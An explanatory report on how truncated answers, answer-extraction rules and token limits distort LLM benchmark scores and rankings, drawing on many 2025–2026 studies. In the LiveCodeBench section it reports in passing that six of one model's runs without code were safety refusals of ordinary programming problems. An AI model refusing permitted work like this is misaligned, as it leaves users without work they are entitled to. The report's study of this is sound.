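Missing answers can also create a false effect within one experiment. In *Retrieved but not ranked*, Rashid and Kellis (2026) tested whether a model solves competition maths problems better after reading a related problem. In a pilot with six conditions, 49.6% of answers hit the token limit. The rate was 38.6% without added context and 50–53% with it.

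Suppose the added text didn't affect the model's ability, and the model got 80% of its finished answers right in every condition. Counting truncated answers as wrong would give 49% without context and 38–40% with it, so reading a related problem would seem to hurt performance. Excluding truncated answers would also make the comparison unfair, because each condition would then cover a different set of problems.

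In the oracle condition of the pilot, which Rashid and Kellis discarded, the model received the ideal related problem. Its reported accuracy was 63.6%, but its accuracy on complete answers was 82.9%. If truncated answers had earned no credit, a truncation rate of 23% would explain the difference. The truncation rate with context was about twice that, so some truncated answers probably did earn credit.

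Hedging can have the same effect as truncation. *AMEL* (2026), a study of how earlier messages affect models' yes-or-no judgements, could not parse 9.7% of responses in its baseline condition, compared with 6.3% to 7.4% in the other three. Two models produced most of these failures, often by answering that it depends. Excluding one of them, Claude Opus 4.6, left the overall effect unchanged to two decimal places.

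One remedy is to compare models or conditions only on items that all of them answered. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary and linguistic analysis, did this for 17 models, which left 187 of 222 questions. No score moved by more than 1.3 points, and the top eight places stayed the same. Some scores fell because this method also removes a model's good answers to questions that another model left blank.

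Comparing conditions only on the problems the model finished in all of them is fair, but those problems may be too easy to show a difference. In a later run by Rashid and Kellis, about 31% of answers hit the limit in each of three conditions, and accuracy was 67–70%. On the 127 of 210 problems that the model finished in all three, accuracy was 97.6–100%, which left almost no room for improvement, whatever the model read first.

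### The case for excluding unfinished items

An unfinished response doesn't show the model's final answer. Marking it wrong records an error that nobody saw and fails to distinguish bad reasoning from running out of space. Li and colleagues include truncated responses in the total for this model but call them failed deliveries rather than reasoning errors.

Some studies also need finished text. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) compares ways of detecting wrong solutions, and a solution that stops mid-sentence could be very easy to detect. Keeping them would have raised the share of errors in one set of Llama 3.1 8B's maths solutions from 31.2% to 37.1%, and the extra errors might have made the detectors look better than they are.

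One objection to excluding these responses is that some have no hidden answer to observe. In a separate check for *Auditing the Judge*, 37% of Llama's truncated problems still ran past 12,288 tokens, three times the original limit. A higher limit might never have produced answers to those. Exclusion also changes what the score describes. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) planned a confirmatory test with a limit of 6,144 tokens, after a pilot on eight problems in which every sample finished. In the main run, 32% of the samples on other problems hit the limit. The study did not evaluate its registered prediction, because the finished samples would have described what fits in 6,144 tokens rather than the model.

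The reply seems stronger for a published score, because the share of items a model answers correctly within a stated limit can be measured without guessing about missing answers. Excluding unanswered items is easier to defend when the cause has nothing to do with the question, such as a server outage, because the answers are then plausibly missing at random. Otherwise, a score that excludes them needs the answer rate beside it, since a model that answers only two questions and gets both right would score 100%.

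### What a confidence interval leaves out

Benchmark scores often come with a 95% confidence interval, which describes how much the score might vary with a different sample of questions. For model A, the usual formula gives 63.9% to 72.1% when unanswered items count as wrong, and 81.5% to 88.5% when they are excluded. The two intervals don't overlap, although both are calculated from the same responses.

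With 50,000 questions and the same proportions, each interval would be a tenth as wide, but the intervals would still centre on 68% and 85%. Unanswered items cause what Manski calls an identification problem, which, unlike statistical imprecision, remains however large the sample gets.

An interval can account for both missing outcomes and sampling error. *Counterfactual Evaluation of Peer-Review Assignment Policies* (2023), a study of how conferences assign reviewers, handled missing outcomes with a method from Guido Imbens and Manski. The method fills in the lowest and then the highest possible values, and widens the resulting bounds to allow for sampling error. In the example, this gives about 64.6% to 90.4% for model A and 68.7% to 79.1% for model B. B's interval lies entirely inside A's, so the data don't show which model is better at answering the questions.

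Manski recounts that the statistician William Cochran, who had helped to propose a similar worst-case calculation in 1954, later judged its intervals too wide to be useful. But the width before sampling error is *U*/*N*, which is 20 points for model A, 4 for model B and 2.1 for GPT-OSS-120B's individual tasks. An evaluator who finds it too wide can try to reduce *U* by extracting more answers from the stored text, raising the token limit or asking the model again.

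## Scoring the same outputs under different rules

Scoring the same stored responses under two rules rules out the prompt, the token limit and random sampling as causes of a difference between the scores. The evaluator can also find the items whose marks changed and read those responses. Re-scoring alone can't show which rule was right, so a person or another model has to read the responses to decide.

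Some comparisons that look like re-scoring also change the prompt. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *OpenTWBench (Open Taiwan Benchmark)*, report that one model's accuracy on the same civics questions rose from 20.8% to 93.9% when they stopped extracting answers with a text pattern and instead took only the contents of a box. But they sent only the question in the first condition and added an instruction to box the answer in the second. The model wrote different responses, so the two scores don't show how much of the 73-point gain came from the change in extraction. One solution is to apply a single pattern to both the old and the new responses, as Berriche and colleagues do for cybersecurity benchmarks.

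Re-scoring also requires the original responses. *Selection, Recombination, or a Fresh Solve?* (2026) compares asking a model to combine several candidate answers with asking it to solve the problem afresh. The original scoring rule took the first valid answer in a response, which could be a candidate the model mentioned only to check it. This could distort the comparison, because only one of the two methods shows the model any candidates. The researchers hadn't kept the original responses, so they had to generate new ones to test a rule that took the final answer instead.

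### Three rules for one set of arithmetic answers

Verma generated one Qwen3-8B response to each of the 1,319 GSM8K test items and scored the same responses under three rules.

| Rule | Correct items | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Last number in the response | 1,192 | 90.37% |
| Number after four hash signs | 1,159 | 87.87% |
| "Answer is", "final answer" or a closing equals sign, then the last number as a fallback | 720 | 54.59% |

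The hash-sign rule missed correct answers when responses continued after the marker or gave the final value later. The last-number rule marked those answers correct. The difference of 33 items is a net figure, so the hash-sign rule may also have marked some items correct that the last-number rule marked wrong.

The third rule had the opposite problem. It extracted answers where the model hadn't declared any, because its patterns also matched intermediate arithmetic. In the ducks problem, a step such as "16 − 3 − 4 = 9" looks much like a final equation, so a rule of this kind could return 9 from a response that goes on to give 18. Although it was meant to be the permissive rule of the three, it gave by far the lowest score, marking 472 fewer items right than the last-number rule.

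Truncation probably explains little of this. In Verma's separate sweep of token limits, only 3% of the model's responses, about 40, reached 512 tokens, the limit used here. If the rate was similar, most of the 472 items had finished responses that the rule parsed incorrectly.

The experiment doesn't show that 90.37% is the right score, because Verma didn't compare the rules with human labels. The sweep reports a "strict" accuracy of 92.04% for the same model, test set and limit, four points above the hash-sign score here. Rule names like "strict" do little to explain such a difference, so readers would need the exact rule and prompt.

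### Five rules and five reasoning models

With only one model, a change of rule can't affect a ranking. Jo and colleagues compared five open reasoning models on MMLU: Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two 8-billion-parameter models distilled from DeepSeek-R1. They counted an item as wrong if the rule found no answer, and they used five rules:

- "Strict-match" looks for a phrase such as "The answer is".
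- "Flexible-extract" looks for an option letter in brackets near the end.
- "Answer-is-correct" accepts more wordings, such as "B is the answer".
- "Last-extract" takes the last option letter that stands alone.
- "Instructed-format" looks for a set answer field, which the prompt tells the model to fill in.

The instructed-format rule adds an instruction, so the model writes a new response instead of having its original one re-scored. The other four rules can be compared on the same text.

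From best to worst, strict-match ranked the Qwen3 models 8B, 32B, 14B. Flexible-extract ranked them 8B, 14B, 32B, and answer-is-correct ranked them 14B, 32B, 8B. The largest model never came first. However, the three models had similar scores under the best rule for each (82.1%, 83.8% and 82.1% in order of size), so a change of a few points was enough to reorder them.

Four extraction rules handled one response from Qwen3-32B differently. The model ended with a clear answer, but it wrote the option's text instead of its letter and wrapped it in typesetting commands. Strict-match extracted no answer. Answer-is-correct missed the final statement and took an answer from the reasoning trace. Last-extract returned C, which was a unit of measurement in the option's text. Only flexible-extract identified the final answer correctly.

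The differences were larger on MMLU-Pro and GSM8K. The table gives scores for the largest Qwen3 model and for R1-Qwen3-8B, one of the distilled models.

| Rule | MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-32B | MMLU-Pro, R1-Qwen3-8B | GSM8K, Qwen3-32B | GSM8K, R1-Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict-match | 15.3% | 10.9% | 3.3% | 0.1% |
| Flexible-extract | 47.2% | 41.3% | 33.3% | 85.1% |
| Answer-is-correct | 68.4% | 53.5% | 89.6% | 83.4% |
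| Last-extract | 66.8% | 45.3% | Not used | Not used |
| Instructed-format (new prompt) | 52.6% | 49.7% | 93.5% | 85.8% |
| Harness's own MMLU-Pro rule | 72.1% | 58.3% | Not used | Not used |

Qwen3-32B's score on GSM8K ranged from 3.3% to 93.5% across the conditions. Without the condition that changed the prompt, its highest score was 89.6%. A much smaller model scored 52 points higher than Qwen3-32B under flexible-extract but 6 points lower under answer-is-correct.

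Differences between plausible rules are a better guide to the risk in a careful evaluation than these extremes. An evaluator who got 3.3% from a model that solves about nine in ten of these problems would suspect the rule, because that score mainly reflects how often the model uses one phrase. On MMLU-Pro, answer-is-correct, last-extract and the harness's own rule gave Qwen3-32B scores between 66.8% and 72.1%, a spread of about five points. In Verma's experiment, the last-number and hash-sign rules gave scores 2.5 points apart. Gaps of that size are much harder to notice, but they can still change the ranking of models with similar scores.

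Jo and colleagues suggest that undisclosed extraction rules may help explain why other researchers can't reproduce published scores, but their own attempt suggests that other factors matter too. The testing firm Artificial Analysis reports 79.8% for Qwen3-32B on MMLU-Pro, while Jo and colleagues got 63.0% using the firm's extraction rules. They think more detailed prompts probably raised the published score. Their limit of 4,096 tokens may also have lowered their own score. They got closer, with 77.0%, when they asked the model for its answer a second time.

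### Answers that software finds but fails to match

In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open models, with between 135 million and 70 billion parameters, on 15 benchmarks with a limit of 2,048 tokens. They prompted the models to end with "Final answer:" and the answer, and used a text pattern to find that line. The table gives the share of unparseable responses for five of the models. MATH and AIME are both sets of competition problems, but AIME is much harder.

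| Model | MMLU | GPQA | GSM8K | MATH | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuroLLM 1.7B | 94.1% | 83.0% | 6.3% | 54.1% | 70.0% |
| Llama-3 8B | 2.6% | 25.2% | 1.2% | 18.5% | 53.3% |
| Llama-3 70B | 0.9% | 7.4% | 25.4% | 92.1% | 100.0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.1% | 3.6% | 0.2% | 5.2% | 33.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.1% | 7.8% | 0.6% | 6.3% | 50.0% |

Larger models generally failed less often, but Llama-3 70B was a clear exception on mathematics. A model that rarely failed on one benchmark could still fail often on another. EuroLLM 1.7B nearly always produced the line on GSM8K but almost never did on MMLU.

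A response can lack the line because the model ignored the instruction or ran out of tokens. The number of correct answers among the unparseable responses gives some indication of which happened. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had a larger language model, Nemotron-Super, label every response as correct or incorrect, and its labels agreed with 97.5% of 3,212 human annotations. On MATH, unparseable responses lowered Llama-3 70B's score by 71.5 points, which means that in about 78% of them the model had solved the problem but left out the line. On AIME 2024, which has 30 problems, Qwen3-32B left 15 responses unparseable, and Nemotron-Super judged only two of them correct. Many of the other 13 may have been truncated, and a better pattern would have recovered little from them.

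Much of the drop in accuracy occurred after extraction, when the software compared the answer with the reference. On multiple-choice benchmarks, Qwen3-32B scored 23.8 points lower under the pattern than under the labels. Missing lines account for 0.5 of those points and failed comparisons for the other 23.3. The model fell about 18 places in the ranking of 36 models, while the much smaller Gemma-3 4B rose about six.

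The pattern captures everything on the line after "Final answer:", so extra text or formatting can stop a correct answer from matching the reference. In one example, Falcon-3 7B solved a geometry problem and wrote "Final answer:" followed by 45 in a box. The software marked the response wrong, although the reference answer was also 45. Better normalisation might fix many of these cases with little work, so the 23 points partly reflect how basic this pattern was.

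Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues instead trained a small classifier, with 210 million parameters, on about a million of the labelled responses. It predicts whether a response is correct from the question, the response and the reference answer. They also tested a cascade that uses less compute because it runs the classifier only when the pattern matches nothing. The table shows how often each method agreed with the labels.

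| Type of benchmark | Pattern | Classifier | Pattern, then classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice | 88.8% | 97.7% | 90.5% |
| Answers drawn from a passage | 73.0% | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Mathematics | 87.3% | 93.9% | 89.9% |

The cascade gained only 1.7 points on multiple choice, compared with 8.9 for the full classifier. Its second step runs only on responses where the pattern found no answer, so it never checks answers that the pattern extracted and the comparison wrongly rejected. Many cascades in published pipelines have the same weakness.

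The classifier's advantage may be somewhat overstated, because Nemotron-Super supplied both the training and test labels. The classifier can learn Nemotron-Super's systematic mistakes and be marked correct for repeating them. It also did badly in some cases that matter for long reasoning. For Ministral-3 3B on AIME 2025, it agreed with the labels on 17 of 30 responses, compared with 24 for the pattern.

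A failed comparison can also create a false research finding. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained Qwen3.5-4B to prefer some responses over others and measured whether it lost other skills. In one test, the model had to read a synthetic passage styled like a company filing and return the stock ticker, section and date. Partway through training, the model began to write "1" where the reference answer had "Item 1".

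At one point in a training run, strict comparison gave an accuracy of 0.550 on 160 items. Accepting "1" for "Item 1" raised it to 0.981, because 69 of the 72 apparent errors differed only in this way. Across eight runs, the same change raised the average from 0.616 to 0.988. Under the strict rule, Yuan would have reported that training had destroyed a skill the model still had. Under the tolerant rule, accuracy on another task, which required choosing one of five labels, still fell from 93.75% to 63.6% by the end of training. Yuan settled on the rule before the main runs, which made it harder to choose one for the result it gave.

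### Larger and more recent models

Most of the models in these experiments are small and open. Stronger models may follow formats more reliably, but there is less evidence on them. In *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, Pall (2026) re-scored twelve models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 406 questions about Indian financial regulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro was Google's flagship for much of 2025, but newer models have since overtaken it.

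The strict rule accepted exact matches, close matches in wording and matching sets of numbers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 76.1% under this rule and ranked tenth of twelve models. When a judge model assessed the same predictions, Gemini scored 94.8% and ranked first. Only one model kept its rank. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores was −0.27, which isn't distinguishable from zero with twelve models.

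Pall also tried a combined rule that accepted an answer if either the strict rule or the judge did. A 70-billion-parameter Llama model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 was last under the strict rule and seventh under the judge alone, but it tied for first under the combined rule. Of this model's answers that the strict rule rejected, the judge reviewed 99 and accepted 93. The judge also rejected some answers that the strict rule accepted, but the combined rule still accepted them. A rule like this can only raise scores, and it raises them most for models when the judge tends to accept the answers that the strict rule rejects.

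The reordering is real, but it doesn't show that Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the twelve. The judge, phi4-mini, has only 3.8 billion parameters, and Pall treats its verdicts as an imperfect measurement. The prompts also conflicted, with a general instruction against any preamble and numerical questions that required models to show their calculations. Gemini 2.5 Pro got only 48.9% of the numerical questions right under the strict rule. Pall tested whether answer length explained such failures and found that it didn't predict which ones the judge would accept, once the analysis accounted for the task and the model.

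Huang and colleagues run a public leaderboard that covers a larger set of more recent models. It scores 108 models on two multiple-choice tests, one drawn from Taiwan's national examinations and one about everyday life in Taiwan. Gemini models, four in all, take the first three places on both tests. Until 14 October 2026, the software used the boxed letter if there was one and otherwise searched the text for an option letter. Huang and colleagues then re-scored the responses using only the box. Of 215 published scores, 185 changed, 49 of them by more than ten points. The median change was a fall of 2.4 points, close to the gap between Verma's two better rules.

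The old cascade had favoured models that ignored the format. The software graded only the boxed answer if there was one, and otherwise searched the response for a letter. One model boxed its answer on 6% of the examination items and ranked two places above a model that did so on 95%.

An 8-billion-parameter model from TAIDE, a family of models tuned for Taiwan, scored 47.9% on the examinations when the software searched the text for an answer and 16.5% when it read only the box. The model boxed an answer in only 32.2% of its responses, and about half of those answers were right, so the lower score mostly reflects how seldom it used a box.

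### Is the format part of the task?

The right score for TAIDE's model, 16.5% or 47.9%, depends on what the benchmark is meant to measure. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues agree that following a format is an important ability, but argue that it shouldn't affect scores for factual knowledge, mathematical reasoning or reading comprehension. A student who asks a model for help with algebra can use a correct answer whether or not it is in a box.

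The argument for strict rules is that models often send their output to other software. Pall gives the example of a compliance system that uses a format-sensitive parser. The parser would fail on the 93 answers that the judge accepted and the strict rule rejected, so the strict score is the accurate one for anyone building that system. A strict rule is also easier to state exactly and apply equally to every model.

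A strict score estimates how often a model delivers a correct answer in a usable form, while a tolerant score comes closer to how often it knows or can work out the answer. The choice can affect research conclusions as well as leaderboards. Huang and colleagues tested whether models tuned for Taiwan rank higher on everyday knowledge than on examinations. Seven such models ranked an average of 6.9 places higher on everyday knowledge when the software read only the box, and 15.6 places higher when it searched the text. They argue that a leaderboard should apply one stated protocol to every model, but that a claim about tuning needs a comparison that format compliance doesn't distort. Their leaderboard now shows both scores.

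The case for a strict rule also depends on a clear prompt. Huang and colleagues' first prompt illustrated the answer format with 甲, the first character in a traditional Chinese series used much like A, B, C and D. Mistral-Large, a 675-billion-parameter model, copied the example and answered with characters from that series instead of letters. Marking those answers wrong penalised the model for following the example, and it came last with 58.2%. Converting the characters to letters gave a predicted score of 83.4%, and a new run with a corrected prompt scored 83.9%, which put the model first. Qwen3.8-27B lost only 17 of 60,389 responses to the faulty prompt, so the error changed the ranking instead of lowering every score equally. The close match between the predicted and actual scores is also unusually direct evidence that re-scoring can predict how a model will do once a formatting problem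 is fixed.

Tolerant rules can credit something the model didn't mean as its answer, and each extra place they search adds to that risk. Accepting more forms of a clearly declared answer, such as "1" for "Item 1", is safer than searching more of the text for any number or letter. Verma recommends checking a rule against a hand-labelled sample that includes responses with intermediate numbers and several boxes, then using the same rule for every model unless the study is about format compliance.

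## What happens when the token limit changes

Changing the token limit, unlike re-scoring, changes the text being scored. To measure the effect, evaluators usually run one model on the same items at several limits, keep the prompt and extraction rule fixed, and record the accuracy and truncation rate at each.

The truncation rate helps explain the accuracy. If accuracy rises as truncation falls, the limit was probably lowering the score. If accuracy is low and hardly any responses hit the limit, Verma advises checking the model, the prompt and the extraction rule instead.

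A model usually isn't told its token limit. *GVS5H* (Gao, Khosrowshahi and colleagues, 2026), a study of coding models, explains that the serving software enforces the limit without mentioning it in the prompt, so the text breaks off. An evaluator can therefore store the responses from one long run, cut them at a lower limit and score what remains. As with re-scoring, random differences between runs then can't explain the difference between the two scores.

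### A sweep without reasoning traces

Verma ran Qwen3-8B on the 1,319 GSM8K test items with its reasoning switched off.

| Token limit | Accuracy | Truncation rate |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.08% | 100.0% |
| 16 | 1.36% | 100.0% |
| 64 | 2.27% | 100.0% |
| 128 | 4.85% | 99.1% |
| 256 | 51.55% | 59.2% |
| 512 | 92.04% | 3.0% |
| 1,024 | 93.18% | 0.2% |

A score of 0.08% is one correct answer. Nearly all of the improvement came between 128 and 512 tokens, where most responses began to fit within the limit. At 256 tokens, 40.8% of the responses finished. Even if all of those were correct, truncated responses must account for at least 10.7 of the 51.55 points.

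In a second sweep, which went up to 4,096 tokens, accuracy plateaued. It was 93.25% at 1,024 and 2,048 tokens and 93.18% at 4,096. Between 1,024 and 4,096 tokens, seven final answers changed, but none became correct and one became wrong. By contrast, raising the limit from 256 to 1,024 tokens on a set of 512 items corrected 197 answers and made no correct answers wrong.

Raising the limit from 1,024 to 4,096 tokens also lengthened the average response only slightly, from 290.4 to 293.3 tokens, because most responses ended on their own. Verma recommends testing several limits on a separate sample and choosing the smallest one with little truncation and a score close enough to the plateau. The evaluator has to repeat this for each model, task, prompt and reasoning mode.

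The prompt can make a large difference to accuracy. Nie and colleagues also ran Qwen3-8B on GSM8K with reasoning off and a limit of 256 tokens, and got 87.5% where Verma got 51.55%. Response length probably explains most of the gap. When the limit was high enough for responses to finish, they averaged about 290 tokens in Verma's runs and about 150 in Nie and colleagues' runs.

### The same limits with reasoning switched on

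Nie and colleagues compared the two modes of Qwen3-8B at equal limits. MATH-500 is a set of 500 competition problems.

| Benchmark and limit | Reasoning on | Reasoning off |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 256 tokens | 18.0% | 87.5% |
| GSM8K, 512 tokens | 56.9% | 93.1% |
| MATH-500, 2,048 tokens | 54.8% | 68.4% |
| MATH-500, 4,096 tokens | 71.0% | 68.6% |

On GSM8K, scores with reasoning matched scores without it only when the token limit reached 2,048. At that limit, responses averaged 744 tokens with reasoning and 153 without. On MATH-500, reasoning was 13.6 points behind at 2,048 tokens and ahead by only 12 problems at 4,096. Nie and colleagues report that scores varied by about five points between types of hardware, so the evidence that the gap closed is stronger than the evidence that reasoning did better. On five reasoning tasks outside mathematics, reasoning overtook non-reasoning between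 1,024 and 2,048 tokens on average.

Larger models' scores seemed to fall further. With a 512-token limit on GSM8K, switching reasoning on lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 36.2 points, a 9-billion-parameter model's by 77.7 points and a 27-billion-parameter model's by 77.1 points. Nie and colleagues attribute this to larger models producing longer traces. Only 0.7% of the 27B model's responses finished within 512 tokens, compared with 37.4% of the 8B model's. Even at 4,096 tokens, the 27B model scored 87.5% with reasoning and 98.0% without.

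Trace length is a convincing explanation, but model size may not be the reason the traces are longer. Model family appears to matter more than parameter count. The 8B model belongs to the Qwen3 family, and the other two belong to the newer Qwen3.5 family. The 9B model is barely larger than the 8B model, yet it lost as much as the 27B model. Nie and colleagues also tested Qwen3-32B on 120 GSM8K problems, and it lost 38.3 points, about as much as the 8B model, which is also Qwen3.

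In *Broken Chains*, Su, Purushothaman and colleagues (2026) tested four more capable models on AIME problems. They measured how many tokens each model used without a limit, then capped it at between 10% and 70% of that number. At 50%, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 17% with ordinary step-by-step reasoning and 53% when told to answer directly. At 10%, Gemini 3 Flash scored 17% with reasoning and 67% without, but Grok 4.1 still scored 83% with reasoning.

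A response that stops before giving an answer scores zero, so accuracy alone doesn't show whether incomplete reasoning misled the models, as Su and colleagues suggest, or they stopped before answering. Truncation rates would have helped, particularly for Grok, which may have shortened its reasoning to fit the limit or may have done some reasoning that the limit didn't cover.

### Truncation at 128,000 tokens

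A limit of 512 tokens is very low for a reasoning model. Gao and colleagues tested whether truncation is still a problem with a limit of 128,000 tokens per response. They ran each model five times on each of the 100 most recent hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a programming benchmark. The table covers those 500 runs for each model, plus a set with a higher limit for Qwen3.8-27B.

| Model | Runs that hit the limit | Runs with no code | Score, all runs | Score, runs with code |
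|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 3 | 9 | 90.4% | 92.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 11 | 10 | 88.4% | 90.2% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 51 | 20 | 84.2% | 87.7% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 0 | 0 | 80.8% | 80.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Luna | 0 | 0 | 70.4% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 150 | 35 | 66.8% | 71.8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B, 250,000 tokens | 124 | 21 | 70.0% | 73.1% |

Qwen3.8-27B hit the token limit in 30% of its runs, compared with 0.6% for Claude Fable 5. Qwen3.8-27B trails GPT-5.6-Luna by 3.6 points when all runs count, but leads by 1.4 points when runs without code are excluded. Both gaps are small relative to the variation between passes, so the data are not enough to tell which model is better.

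Runs can lack code for reasons other than truncation. Six of Claude Fable 5's nine runs without code were safety refusals, so most of its 1.7-point gain from excluding all nine is unrelated to the token limit.

At least 115 of Qwen3.8-27B's 150 truncated responses still contained code. If the limit fell inside the reasoning trace, the software searched the unfinished trace for a program, so the score of 66.8% already includes any correct programs it found there.

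To measure the limit's effect, Gao and colleagues generated Qwen3.8-27B's responses with a limit of 250,000 tokens and then cut the stored text at 128,000. The higher limit raised the score by 3.2 points, or 16 correct runs. Of the 150 responses truncated at 128,000 tokens, 26 finished under the higher limit and the other 124 were still unfinished. The cost of a pass through the 100 problems rose from $18.95 to $26.95. The limit could not go much higher because the model's context window holds 262,144 tokens, including the prompt.

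*ATLAS* found similar differences between reasoning models from 2025. With a limit of 32,768 tokens, the truncation rate was zero for o4-mini, 1.6% for o3, 2.2% for DeepSeek-R1, 3.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 8.2% for Doubao-Seed-1.6 and 10.4% for Grok-4. Doubling the limit raised scores by 0.8 to 2.8 points for the five models tested at both settings. Gemini 2.5 Pro led o3 by 1.5 points at the lower limit, but the two tied at 36.6% at the higher one.

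Some of that change may be random. o3 gained 2.8 points, but if only 1.6% of its responses hit the lower limit, letting them all finish could add at most 1.6 points. The rest of the gain must come from differences between runs, unless the score and the 1.6% figure describe different settings of o3. They may, since only the score is labelled "High".

The same reasoning can rule out truncation as the only cause of a score gap. In *GTA* (2026), a benchmark of graph problems, two versions of a system differed by 7.0 points on easy problems and 3.8 on hard ones. Only 0.5% of responses to easy problems and 2.1% of responses to hard ones reached the 8,192-token limit, so truncation couldn't account for the whole gap. But this argument requires a separate truncation rate for each version, because an average could hide a version that reaches the limit more often.

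### Unfinished work and repetition loops

A higher token limit can help when a response was cut off during useful reasoning. If the model had already reached an answer and was still checking it, a better extraction rule may be enough to recover the answer. Neither will get an answer from a model that is stuck repeating the same few words.

*Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) reports 408 reruns of unfinished reasoning with a limit of about 64,000 tokens, of which 341 produced a valid final answer. This suggests that most of the models could answer with more tokens, but a rerun is also a fresh attempt, and some responses may have finished because the model reasoned more briefly the second time. The study also notes that rerunning only the unfinished items gives a different sample from running every item at the higher limit.

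Gao and colleagues found clear loops in eight of Qwen3.8-27B's runs, where the reasoning became unstable and used all 250,000 tokens without producing any code. In one, the model wrote the same phrase 7,743 times. The researchers think that in most of the other truncated responses, the model reached a solution and then kept rechecking it until it ran out of tokens.

Loops also caused most of the truncation in Jo and colleagues' tests at 4,096 tokens, so they aren't limited to very long responses. Raising the limit for looping responses uses more tokens without changing the truncation rate. An evaluator can find many loops by counting repeated phrases near the end of each truncated response, then report them separately from reasoning that was still making progress.

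### Does the limit change which items look hard?

Researchers often use a model's success rate to label items as easy or hard, and a low token limit can distort those labels. Nie and colleagues call 419 GSM8K problems, 31.8% of the test set, "impossible" because Qwen3-8B solved none of them with reasoning on at any tested limit up to 512 tokens. But the model got 93.1% of the test set right with reasoning off, and did about as well with reasoning on at 2,048 tokens, so it must be able to solve most of the "impossible" problems.

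A low limit can also hide differences in difficulty. MATH-500 problems range in difficulty from level 1 to level 5. With reasoning on and a 512-token limit, Qwen3-8B solved 11.6% of level 1 problems and 2.2% of level 5 problems, so almost all the problems looked hard. With a 2,048-token limit, it solved 81.4% of level 1 and 21.6% of level 5.

Chakma, Sakib and colleagues (2026) found in *Unlearnable, or Unmeasured?* that the token limit had much less effect. They studied how reliably researchers can identify problems that are hard for a model in training. They sampled 128 responses to each of 1,023 competition problems from Qwen2.5-0.5B, a very small model, and labelled a problem hard if at most 10% of the responses were right. They then raised the limit from 1,024 tokens to 5,120 and repeated the test.

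Raising the token limit fivefold reduced the truncation rate from 9.6% to 3.2% but barely changed which problems were labeled hard. Chakma and colleagues compared two sets of hard problems by dividing the number of problems in both sets by the number in at least one. This overlap was 0.898 between the two limits and 0.877 between two runs at the same limit, so raising the limit changed the labels no more than repeating the test did.

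These results are compatible because about nine in ten of the small model's responses already finished within the lower limit, while more than six in ten of Qwen3-8B's reached the 512-token limit. Also, a label changes only if a problem crosses the 10% line, so average accuracy could rise while the set of hard problems stayed nearly the same. The finding is good evidence that a modest truncation rate needn't change difficulty labels much, but it provides little evidence about models that write 100,000 tokens on a single problem.

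### Failure or measurement error?

Some researchers treat a truncated response as a failure, because a user with the same budget would have paid for the tokens and received no answer. Zhang and colleagues counted 17 responses as failures for this reason in their contract tests, across six runs with Qwen models. *ATLAS* likewise treats high truncation rates as a sign that models reason for too long and need to become more efficient.

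This view reflects a real difference between models. In the coding tests, Qwen3.8-27B wrote about 7.4 million tokens per pass at the 128,000-token limit, more than 20 times as many as GPT-5.6-Luna did. Excusing its truncated responses would hide part of the cost of using it.

Others treat truncation as a measurement error, because the evaluator chose the limit. *What Broke & Why* points out that evaluators often copy a limit from a setup for models that don't write reasoning traces. The score then reflects the limit more than the model's ability, so the book recommends raising the limit and measuring again.

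*Same question, different history* (2026), a study of how language and national identity affect models' accounts of history, treats truncated answers as unusable measurements. With a fixed token limit, glm-5.1 completed only about 23% of its answers and minimax-m2.7 about 80%. The researchers switched off reasoning for both models, raised the limit for minimax-m2.7 and generated the answers again, which brought the completion rates to about 95% and 99%. This recovered most of the missing answers, but it also changed what the study measured, since a model might give a different account without reasoning first.

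The source of the limit seems the best guide to which view applies. For Claude Fable 5 and the GPT-5.6 models, 128,000 tokens is the provider's maximum for one response, so no customer could have gotten a longer one. A response cut off there is a failure for any user who needs the answer in a single response. Users wouldn't face a 512-token limit copied from an old configuration file, unless the evaluator is testing a service with that limit.

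The measurement-error view also gives no clear point at which to stop raising the limit. Qwen3.8-27B still hit the limit in about a quarter of its runs when the limit was close to the largest its context window allowed. Evaluators can avoid choosing one limit by publishing scores at several, so that readers can find the one closest to their own budget. But this multiplies the compute needed, unless evaluators cut stored responses at each limit, as Gao and colleagues did.

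### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

The best-known argument about token limits began in June 2025. *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues) tested reasoning models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, on puzzles of gradually increasing size. Accuracy fell to almost zero beyond a certain size, and the researchers, most of them at Apple, concluded that the models had a fundamental limitation in reasoning.

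One of the puzzles was the Tower of Hanoi, in which the solver moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks, the shortest solution takes 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves, which is 255 for eight disks and 32,767 for fifteen. The models had to list every move, and one wrong move made the whole response wrong. The limit for Claude and DeepSeek was 64,000 tokens.

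Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, replied that the grader counted an inability to write out a very long list as an inability to reason. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes about 41,000 tokens and fits within the limit, but the solution for 13 disks takes about 82,000, so a model can't write it out in full even if it can solve the puzzle.

Lawsen also found an error in the grading of the River Crossing puzzle. In this puzzle, pairs of actors and agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. With six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution, but the grader still gave the models zero for failing to solve it.

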